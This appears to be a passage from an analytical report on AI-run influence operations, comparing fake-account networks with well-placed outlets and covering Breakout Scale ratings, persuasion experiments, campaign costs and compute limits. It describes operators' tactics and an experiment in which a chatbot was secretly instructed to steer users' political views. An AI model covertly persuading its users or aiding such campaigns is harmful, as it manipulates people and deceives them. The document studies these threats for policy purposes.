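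Counting links to unreliable outlets also misses misleading uses of reliable ones. *Scientists demonstrate how reliable news sources are weaponized to spread falsehoods* (Petrova, 2026) describes research showing that people who often share fake news also share accurate articles from reputable outlets that seem to support false claims. The AAAS press release covers a separate study, in which factual but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 46 times as much as posts flagged as misinformation. An operator who used such material would barely appear in a count of fake news.

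Neither Twitter study measured what happens when a journalist or politician picks up a claim. The review *Citizens Versus the Internet* cites research finding that, from 2014 to 2016, fake news sites and partisan media each influenced which topics the other covered. A post that changed nobody's mind on Twitter could still have reached millions of people through television. A survey comparing people with many Russian posts in their feeds to people with few can't detect this, because both groups watch the same television.

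The same problem applies to trust in elections. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. People could come to believe that from the news without ever having a Russian post in their feeds.

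## AI-run influence operations and the audiences they reached

Eady and colleagues could tell whose Twitter feeds had contained Russian posts in 2016, and Appel and colleagues could tell whose screens had shown deceptive posts in 2020. Nobody has published comparable data on the operations exposed in 2025 and 2026. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies whose AI models the operators used. These companies can see what an operator asked a model to write, but usually not who read the output. They sum up an operation's reach in a single rating from one to six, so any comparison of large networks with well-placed ones depends heavily on what that rating measures.

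### The Breakout Scale

The Breakout Scale rates influence operations by how far their content travels beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, proposed it in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution.

| Category | What happens to the content |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without catching on |
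| Three | It appears on several platforms and real people there pick it up |
| Four | News media outside the social platforms carry it |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

Audience size alone doesn't raise a rating on the scale. A video with a large audience on one platform can stay near the bottom, while a claim that one small newspaper prints can reach Category Four. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation whose YouTube videos drew about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that people reshared them or that news media picked them up.

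The scale also doesn't take into account the number of agents or accounts, so it is useful for examining whether that number matters. But an operation's category depends partly on placement. An operation that controls a radio station is already close to Category Four, however few people listen, while one with only fake accounts can't get there until a journalist or broadcaster picks up its content. If operations with media outlets score higher than networks of fake accounts, that is partly because of how the scale defines its categories.

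### Nine operations that used Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used its Claude models. The table lists what each one ran and where its content appeared.

| Operation | What it ran | Where the content appeared | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | One person producing batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One |
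| French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Its own sites and accounts | Two |
| Turkish firm targeting Malaysian voters | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Its own accounts on several platforms | Two |
| Iranian opposition in exile | At least four media staff and a shared AI agent | Its own television, radio and social media | Two |
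| Campaign for UAE officials against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 accounts and a front charity | Several platforms | Three |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | One person with 29 Claude accounts | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Iranian state bodies | Three Claude accounts and dozens of activists | Over 100 channels on Iranian platforms, and foreign ones | Three |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | One organiser in the capital | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
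| Russian state media | Four Claude accounts | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None given |

The Claude accounts in the table are customer accounts with Anthropic, which say little about how many identities an operator had on social media.

The Malaysian operation had the most fake accounts but reached only Category Two. The operation in the Central African Republic received the highest rating, although Anthropic mentions no large network of fake accounts there.

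The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 per site, but most of those that Anthropic examined drew little visible response from real people. Some early followers of its X accounts were fake personas, so its follower counts overstated its audience.

The Malaysian operation combined 1,000 accounts with voter targeting. That is fewer than five accounts for each of the country's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The Turkish firm had census data and millions of voter records covering all of them, and planned its messages around race, religion and royalty. This kind of targeting helps an operator choose a message, but it doesn't place accounts in voters' social networks or make voters listen to strangers.

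The firm's software had a setting for how many artificial views each target should get, and Anthropic saw a request for a million on the prime minister's account. Spread over 1,000 fake accounts, that would be 1,000 views each, possibly with no human viewers. The firm's dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures.

### One organiser and a radio station

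The Russian operation in the Central African Republic ran through Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station. A Russian-speaking organiser in Bangui used Claude daily to turn pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into scripts and posts that appeared to come from local journalists. The organiser also offered places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists in exchange for airtime, which helped get the material onto the national broadcaster.

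The station had a staff, so it would be misleading to call this a one-person operation. The organiser used Claude to write their contracts, score their articles and recommend whom to dismiss. According to All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, the Russian mercenary company Wagner created and funded the station in 2017, years before anyone could have used a chatbot to write its scripts. Claude made the operation cheaper to run, but the operators already had the audience.

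The same is true of the four people who used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media. One of their Telegram posts had about 2,000 views, and at least one other piece of their work aired in Russia. Those outlets would have broadcast something in any case, and Anthropic couldn't tell how much of their output had passed through Claude. A high rating therefore applies to the whole operation and may be weak evidence of what AI added to it.

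Nimmo made a similar point when OpenAI published an earlier set of cases. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could increase the volume of content and improve translation, but didn't solve the main problem of getting content in front of people in a believable way.

Radio may be an especially effective place for influence operations in Africa. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. A survey of 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025 found that radio was the most widely used news source. An operator with a thousand X accounts can't reach most of those listeners directly.

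Campaigns can also reach people indirectly. Schroeder and colleagues point out that many journalists, politicians and religious leaders are online, and that online posts feed radio talk shows. Someone who hears a claim on such a show can't see that the accounts behind it looked fake. Journalists who treat social media as a measure of public opinion could also mistake a fake consensus for a real one. If so, a large network might matter mainly because a few well-placed people believe it. Anthropic found no sign that this had happened with the French agency's network, which published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo.

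### How far to trust the ratings

Anthropic doesn't seem to have applied the middle of the scale consistently. It put the Malaysian network in Category Two because its accounts were on several platforms but nothing had broken out. It put the UAE campaign in Category Three because the activity ran across several platforms, but didn't report any breakout there either. It also put the Bangladeshi videos in Category Three, although it found no evidence that they had spread beyond the accounts that posted them. By the usual definition, the UAE and Bangladeshi cases both look more like Category Two.

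The Iranian exile group owned television, satellite and shortwave channels and was rated Category Two, while the Russian operation with an FM station was rated Category Four. The Russian operation may have been rated higher because other outlets in the Central African Republic carried its material. But both operations used broadcasters on their own side, so a gap of two categories seems too large.

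If Categories Two and Three are hard to tell apart, the only clear contrast among Anthropic's nine cases is between the radio station and the other eight. One case is too few to estimate how much more placement matters than the number of agents.

Ratings also miss small audiences that matter. The Iranian exile group had its AI agent copy a real activist's writing style from about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, then hold live political conversations with his contacts. It also sent more than 30 contacts a made-up news headline. They thought the message came from someone they knew, so they were probably much easier to influence than 30 strangers on X. Being drawn into conversation with the wrong person could also endanger people inside Iran.

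The UAE campaign profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two people to give to the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's overview of its cases describes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its account of this campaign Anthropic says it can't confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. It is therefore unclear whether the campaign's most valuable placement worked.

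### Planted articles and mass comments

One Iranian operation tried both numbers and placement, which makes it the most useful single case. OpenAI disclosed the operation, which it called Bogus Bylines, in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets, dating from July 2025 to October 2026. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

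The operation's comments drew few likes, views or replies. Its articles appeared mostly in small and medium-sized publications, but one of them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI put the operation in Category Four because it had placed articles in mainstream outlets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes* (2026).

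The French agency published about 90 times as many articles as the Iranian operators, but on its own sites, and ended up two categories lower. The Iranian operators needed to persuade only about a dozen editors, each of whom already had readers. This is a simple form of network targeting, and it required no map of a social network because publications list their editors.

Skill or money can't explain the difference, because the same people ran the comments and the articles, on similar subjects and over the same period. But OpenAI had different evidence for each. It could see how people responded to the comments, whereas for the articles it reported the size of an outlet's following. Only a small fraction of a page's followers see any one post, and even fewer read a long article about the Middle East, so some of the planted articles may have had only a few hundred readers.

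OpenAI looked at the other campaigns that the banned accounts had mentioned. It concluded that those that placed false stories in established media appeared to have reached more people than those that used fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Removing accounts may do little to stop this kind of placement. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that one of the seven invented names, "Michael Harrison", had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. OpenAI was still finding new articles under the fake bylines in October.

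### A think tank whose staff didn't know

OpenAI gave the Russian operation in the same disclosure a higher rating. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that this was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI has uncovered 30 covert operations in two and a half years.

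The operators ran a "Social Research Center" in Latin America through a fake persona called Mia Clark. They hired local people, who apparently did genuine research without knowing they worked for Russians. Separately, the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation. At least some of the claims spread widely enough that fact-checkers and officials responded.

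Much of what the centre published seems to have been its employees' own work. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unnamed superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to write campaign content. Counting AI agents would therefore have missed most of this operation, which depended on real people whom others had no reason to distrust.

Operators' reports to their superiors can also be unreliable evidence. OpenAI said that both the Russian and Iranian operators used questionable or deceitful methods to exaggerate their effectiveness. The operators' claims include a response from a member of the European Parliament, and an investigator who had only their reports might have believed every claim. People who run influence operations have to justify their budgets, and large numbers of accounts, posts and views are easy to put in a report. This may partly explain why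 operators keep building large networks that few people pay attention to.

Both operations relied on existing ideas. OpenAI compared the Iranian journalists to "Alice Donovan", a reporter whom a Russian campaign invented in 2017, and said the two operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI.

Two other sets of cases from 2026 fit the same pattern. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel with a website full of academic work. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operation used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, but the posts typically got few views. About a dozen Telegram channels linked to the operation did better, most with 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end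 of Category Three and thought its believable-looking institution mattered more than its current audience, because the operators could have expanded it later.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two Chinese campaigns, one blaming data centres for higher electricity prices and the other attacking American tariffs. The tariff campaign got a Category One rating. Most of its posts drew little or no response, and many of the X accounts around it had few followers or none. The people behind the data centre campaign also tried a form of placement by posing as Chinese immigrants in the US and writing messages that encouraged a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living there, to talk about American policy failures. If the YouTuber had done so, viewers would have heard the criticism from a real person who believed it. OpenAI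 didn't report whether the messages had any effect.

### Accounts run by agents

In most of these cases, people planned the campaign and used a model to help. In September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns in which AI agents did much more. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), groups in China, Iran and Israel used Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents created networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and used them to post false information about politics and current events. American officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign.

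The investigation gives the clearest figures for IntelEye, an Israeli company whose founders had worked for the spyware maker NSO Group. IntelEye bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave agents control of them, but only about 1,000 worked. Ahead of the Israeli elections, the agents posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and commented on other people's posts to boost engagement. Maor Sellek, one of the founders, said they weren't very successful.

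Sellek also said that the company doesn't run influence campaigns and was doing defensive research to see how people could misuse such models. Such a company has good reason to play down its results, so its own assessment is weak evidence that the agents failed. The drop from 10,000 accounts to 1,000 is more informative, because it shows that counting the accounts bought would overstate the campaign's working size by a factor of ten.

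These campaigns may not be the swarms that Daniel Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warned about in January. In *Automated Disinformation*, published in October, Schroeder and colleagues write that there is "currently no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. They expect combinations of people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms.

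The two accounts are compatible, because running many accounts with agents isn't enough to make a swarm, whose agents must also keep lasting identities, coordinate and adapt. Several operations had some of these features:

- The Iranian exile group's agent kept long-term memory files and could produce content without a person directing every session, but a committee approved the work.
- The UAE campaign gave Claude the same persona and mission in hundreds of sessions, with a single person in charge.
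- The Bangladeshi operator had a program that wrote fake news in fixed batches with little supervision, and a second one that queued the videos long in advance. That is highly automated, but it's nearly the opposite of adapting to an audience.

The lack of clear evidence doesn't rule out successful swarms, since a swarm that worked well would look like many unconnected people. But what investigators have found so far doesn't support the idea that agents can win an audience just by running more accounts.

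### Is the number of fake accounts growing?

The number of posts by pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X fell by half between 2024 and 2026, according to *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a report by the American national security contractor Two Six Technologies. The company had looked for a rise in the number of accounts, which would be expected if AI had made fake accounts cheaper to run. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The accounts posted more images, used more languages and behaved less like bots. Two Six concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it.

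The typical account received only one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. The exceptions were about 15 pro-Russian accounts a year, at most 0.3% of the pro-Russian total, that had tens of thousands of followers and received 17 to 22 engagements per post. In 2026, 72% of their posts contained original content, compared with 10% for all the accounts, so they also supplied much of what the others passed on.

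This resembles Twitter in 2016, when 1% of the Russian accounts supplied 89% of the exposure. But many ordinary accounts can together collect more engagement than a few outliers. Suppose 8,000 ordinary accounts and 15 outliers each post once, and the outliers receive 20 engagements per post, for a total of 300. If the ordinary accounts receive one engagement for every ten posts, they collect 800. If they receive one for every 50 posts, they collect 160. The published figures don't show which group had more in total, and some of the engagements came from other fake accounts.

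The finding on account numbers has limits too. Two Six sells this kind of analysis and offers the full report on request, so outsiders can't easily check the method from the published summary. Its software had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts it flagged was a mistake. Its recall was 83%, so it missed about one in six of the accounts it was looking for. The study covered only X, and only accounts that lasted and at least sometimes posted openly for Russia or China or against Ukraine. It would have missed a new network of AI personas that discussed only American school boards.

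The fall in bot-like behaviour may mean that fake accounts are getting better at passing for people, in which case software may find a smaller share of them each year. If that share fell from 83% to 50%, the true number could grow by about two-thirds while the count stayed the same. Two Six doesn't report such a drop, but a steady count indicates a steady number of fake accounts only if detection has kept up.

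Two Six also found no sign that Russian and Chinese operators were widely using agents to create accounts, whereas the Times investigation describes agents creating them. The two reports may cover different operations, since the Times also covered Iranian and Israeli groups and other platforms. Together, they suggest that some operators had begun using agents to open accounts, but that this had not yet visibly increased the number of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X.

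### Which operations get exposed

All the operations described above were detected, and undetected ones may differ from them. Large networks are easier to find because their accounts leave more matching traces. The French agency registered its sites within ten weeks and hosted them together, and on one day in September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. The radio operation left no such traces, and Anthropic began investigating it after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner.

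Differences in how operations are detected could distort the comparison between large networks and small, well-placed operations. In an invented example, there are 100 of each, and 10 of each reach a lot of people. Investigators find half of the large networks whether or not they succeed, but notice a small operation only once it has reached a lot of people. Among the operations they find, about 10% of the large networks but all of the small operations would have reached a lot of people, even though the true rate is 10% for both.

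| | Large networks | Small, well-placed operations |
|---|---|---|
| Total number | 100 | 100 |
| Reach a lot of people | 10 | 10 |
| Exposed | 50 | 10 |
| Exposed and reached a lot of people | 5 | 10 |
| Apparent success rate | 10% | 100% |

Placement would look ten times as effective as the number of agents even though the two worked equally often. Real investigators do better than this, since Anthropic found the small Kenyan operation even though it had failed. Still, the exposed cases probably include too many large failures and too few small ones.

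Investigators also stop operations at different ages. Anthropic says it disrupted the French network before the network could build a real audience. The Malaysian operation's fake news site was at most four months old when Anthropic published its findings, while Radio Lengo Songo had been running for about nine years. Truong and colleagues' simulations suggest that a network does most of its damage once real people follow it, which takes time. The low ratings, though fair at the time the networks were stopped, are therefore weak evidence of what they would have achieved in two more years.

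Anthropic and OpenAI can catch only people who use their services, so they cannot see an operator who runs a downloaded model on private computers. OpenAI reported in February that China's strategy for what it calls "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese models of this kind. The operators who appear in company reports may therefore be the less careful ones. The companies also rate their own cases and have an interest in showing that they stop misuse early.

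Follower counts can overstate an operation's audience. OpenAI examined an X account called Focus Lens News that had 17,000 followers. It had posted for three days in 2014 under another name and then gone silent until 2024, which is typical of an account that someone has taken over. Its followers had probably followed it for other content, and many may no longer have been using X.

None of these investigations measured whether anyone changed their mind, so a rating of Four or Five can't be turned into a number of people persuaded. A rough calculation can illustrate the scale. If 1% of the 2 million followers of the outlet that published the Iranian articles saw one of them, it would reach 20,000 people and, at the invented rate of 0.1%, change the views of 20. If a dozen Telegram channels each had 15,000 separate, real followers and all of them read the message, the same rate would give 180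 people. Both figures are far higher than a thousand accounts achieve when mostly other fake accounts see their posts, but they are small in a country of millions.

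## What an extra agent costs, what it persuades and where compute limits would bind

Survey experiments measure how much one contact with an AI changes a person's views, which is the third factor in the accounting formula. These experiments take place in an artificial setting, but they are the best evidence available.

### One conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid almost 77,000 British adults to discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Each model had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants then rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with a control group. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised average agreement by 11.8 points. (This doesn't mean that 12 people in 100 changed sides, since many people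 moved a little.)

Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted people's views about 70% as much as chatting with it, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was about two-thirds. Giving a model information about the person, such as their existing views, added less than half a point on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be persuasive. If this holds outside surveys, an operator gains little from tailoring arguments to each target, and network targeting helps mainly by determining who sees the argument.

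In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested newer models against people, some of whom could win large cash prizes.

| Who argued | Rise in average agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
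| AI models | about 13 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points, a little under a third, and only matched that of the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones.

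Most of the effect had faded when the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, a median of 10 months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Models have also become more persuasive relative to ordinary campaigning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos and ads. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign ads. In the earlier study, a chatbot introduced itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, which made no detectable difference to how far their views moved. Posing as a person may therefore help an agent get into a group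 or start a conversation, but there is little sign that it makes the agent's arguments more convincing.

Paid participants in the 2026 experiments on political issues talked for a median of 14 minutes, but few strangers on social media will give a fake account that much time.

### An assistant that already has an audience

A chatbot that people consult every day already has an audience. The company that runs it could reach all its users by changing one set of instructions, without fake accounts or a swarm of agents.

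Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much such steering would achieve. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built with web search and most other features of commercial chatbots. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally, for instance when someone asked about jobs or money. After eight weeks of this, some of the people who had used an unmodified chatbot had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

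Covert steering moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. Both figures are changes in the share of people who support the policy, so they fit the accounting formula directly. The interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on this question could be zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but statistically significant.

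Some of the gap arose because users rarely saw the message. The topic was chosen because it could come up naturally in many conversations, but after five weeks few users had seen the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to the home screen. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention. When it did raise the topic, it devoted a median of 54 words to it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

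But the people who did hear the covert argument also moved only about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation, on the combined scale. Timing may explain part of this, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight after it ended, while a covert mention could be weeks old by the final survey. Among users who had an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, the estimated effect of hearing it was about two-fifths of the open conversation's. Velez and colleagues made that comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive. They also found that people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded. All those arguments came from one source, so this doesn't show what effect several sources would have had.

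A shift of one percentage point is still many people if the audience is large. If a company steered an assistant with 10 million users and got the same result, 100,000 of them would change their minds, compared with 50 people in the invented campaign of 1,000 accounts. The comparison favors the assistant, because participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week to be paid and the researchers expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue. Compared with users of the unmodified chatbot, users of the steered one also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, which a company would have to weigh against whatever it gained.

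### What the text costs

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads.

If 1,000 accounts each publish 50 posts a day, and each post takes 2,000 tokens, including the thread the agent reads before it replies, the campaign uses 100 million tokens a day. At 50 cents per million tokens, that costs $50 a day, or five cents per account.

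Long conversations use far more tokens. In the 2026 experiments, a model wrote about 6.5 replies of 294 words each, or roughly 2,500 tokens in total. It also rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If its instructions take 500 tokens and the other person types about 25 words at a time, as in Chen and colleagues' 2025 study, it reads about 11,000 tokens over the conversation. A million such conversations would use 13.5 billion tokens, as much as the 1,000 accounts would use in 135 days.

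The table uses list prices from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and, for GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's rate card. The only 50-cent price, for GPT-6 Luna, comes from a blog post by Yotta Labs (2026).

| Model | Price per million tokens (read / written) | A day of posts, if the agents write every token | A day of posts, if they read 90% of the tokens | A million long conversations |
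|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $50 | $14 | $2,350 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.22 / $0.66 | $66 | $26 | $4,070 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1,000 | $280 | $47,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4,000 | $1,120 | $188,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $5,000 | $1,400 | $235,000 |

These costs could be lower, because providers discount text that a model has recently read, or higher, because many models write out long reasoning before they answer, which customers also pay for.

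The $50 therefore holds only for the cheapest models. With the strongest ones, a year of posts would cost up to $1.8 million, which would matter to most operators. But short comments probably don't need the strongest models, and price changes on the cheap ones make little difference to the total bill. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the peak price of a million output tokens on its Flash model from $0.28 to $1.32 (Fortune, 2026). For the 1,000 accounts, that would raise the daily bill from $28 to at most $132, and a state-backed operator is very unlikely to give up over the difference.

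The savings over human labour are largest for conversations. A million conversations of 14 minutes would take people about 233,000 hours, which would cost £2.8 million at the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their crowd workers. Those human persuaders would have about a third of the models' effect.

### What accounts and audiences cost

Accounts are cheap too. Most platforms send a code by text message before they open an account, and vendors sell ways to pass this check. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) describes an index of these prices, with a global average of 10 cents for X and Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. A thousand X accounts would cost about $100, or as much as two days of posts at the cheapest rate.

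Some purchases fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If only one in ten accounts works, as with IntelEye's purchase, 1,000 working X accounts cost $1,000, the same as only 20 days of cheap posts.

Prices also vary by country. Over the year to July 2025, the average check cost 26 cents in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID. At Japan's price, 1,000 accounts would cost almost $5,000, as much as 100 days of cheap posts. A rule on SIM cards could therefore raise the cost of large numbers of accounts more than DeepSeek's price rise did. The rule would have to apply in many countries, because someone can register a Facebook account in one country and use it to post about another.

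Getting people to listen costs more than generating the text. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to chat with an AI about politics, and got 55 conversations. Each conversation cost $3.63 in ads and about 5 cents in computing power. At the same rate, a million conversations would need $3.6 million in ads, while the text would cost between $2,350 and $235,000. Money might not be enough, because even at the response rate of their second ad, which offered a dollar for taking part, about 113 million people would have to see the ad to produce a million conversations.

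A chatbot costs an estimated $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for ordinary video ads. This comparison isn't reliable, because it assumes that the chatbot keeps all of its survey effect but that ads keep only 1% of theirs, the experts' lowest guess. At the median guess of 14%, ads cost about $7 per vote.

The cost of posts per person reached depends on how many real people see each account. In the invented campaign, each account reaches 50 people, or 50,000 in all. A month of the cheapest posts plus the accounts costs about $1,600, or 3 cents per person. Campaign workers told Chen and colleagues that YouTube ads cost about $50 per 1,000 showings before the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. With an audience this small, the swarm is only slightly cheaper than ads, though it buys a month of contact instead of one showing. If Claude Fable 5.2 wrote every token, the swarm would cost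 about $2.40 per person. If each account reached 1,000 people, the cheap version would cost less than a fifth of a cent per person, a much larger saving than a still cheaper model could bring.

### Limits on training

The main legal limits that use computing power are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its limit at 10²⁶ and requires large developers above it to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

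In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested models above and below these compute limits. The operation counts are estimates, and the one for GPT-4.5 depends on remarks by industry insiders.

| Model | Training operations | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? | Rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with persuasion tuning | 7.5 × 10²³ | No | No | about 9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 8.6 |
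| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | 9.1 |

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that anyone can download. Training it took about a thirteenth of the operations that would put it over the EU line, yet after tuning it was roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. That result depended on a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of mind. At each turn the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the GPT-4o version picked the best. Without this help the small model shifted opinions by about 6 points, which is probably closer to what an operator with only a downloaded copy would get.

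Moving the compute limits would not help much. Across all the models, ten times as much training compute was associated with a 1.6-point larger effect. To reduce a model's effect by 5 points, a legislature would have to limit its training to about 1/1,400 as many operations, and that limit would also cover many harmless models. How a company tunes a model after the main training can matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table have the same estimated compute, but their effects differ by 3 points.

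A threshold may do more against swarms than this suggests, because operators need more than persuasiveness. An agent that runs accounts for weeks without help probably has to be more capable than one that writes a good paragraph, and capable models usually take more compute to train. But the groups in the New York Times investigation used Chinese models that anyone can download, and still got agents to handle whole campaigns. Once a model's files are public, a duty on its developer doesn't stop anyone from running it. Schroeder and colleagues also note that open releases make it easier for new operators to start.

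The two laws also differ in the harms they cover. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes such as weapons and cyberattacks, so an influence operation would rarely qualify. The EU's code of practice for developers above its compute threshold names harmful manipulation as a risk they should assess.

### Limits on running models

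Other limits could apply to inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. A government or a provider could cap how much each customer uses. Providers already set such limits, mostly to share their machines among customers. DeepSeek allows 2,500 simultaneous requests to its Flash model and 500 to its Pro model, presumably for each customer.

The next table assumes that a model takes 20 seconds over each post or reply, and spreads the work evenly over the day.

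| Campaign | Tokens per day | Requests in progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 50 posts a day | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 accounts, 50 posts a day each | 100 million | 12 |
| A million long conversations in a month | 450 million | 50 |
| A million long conversations in a day | 13.5 billion | 1,500 |

All four fit within the limit on the Flash model, though the last would exceed it at busy hours because people mostly reply when they are awake. On the Pro model, the million conversations would take three days.

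A cap would have to be much tighter to have any effect. With a cap of ten simultaneous requests, an operator could still run 860 of the 1,000 accounts, but the million conversations would take 150 days. A tight cap would therefore limit long conversations well before it limited posts, and it would hinder operators most just before an election. It would especially restrict the method that improved the small Llama model, because that method writes a dozen replies for every one it sends.

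Operators could respond to a cap by shortening the conversations. The models in the 2026 experiments kept more than two-thirds of their effect when their replies were four-fifths shorter, so even an effective cap would leave most of the persuasion intact. A cap would also restrict ordinary companies. With a limit of ten simultaneous requests, a shop's customer-service chatbot could hold about 6,600 long conversations a day, fewer than a large retailer would need.

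Providers could set higher caps for customers who verify their identity. Without identity checks a cap does little, because one person can open many accounts, as the Bangladeshi operator with 29 Claude accounts did. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. The reporting requirement would miss most influence operations, because they run models but don't train them.

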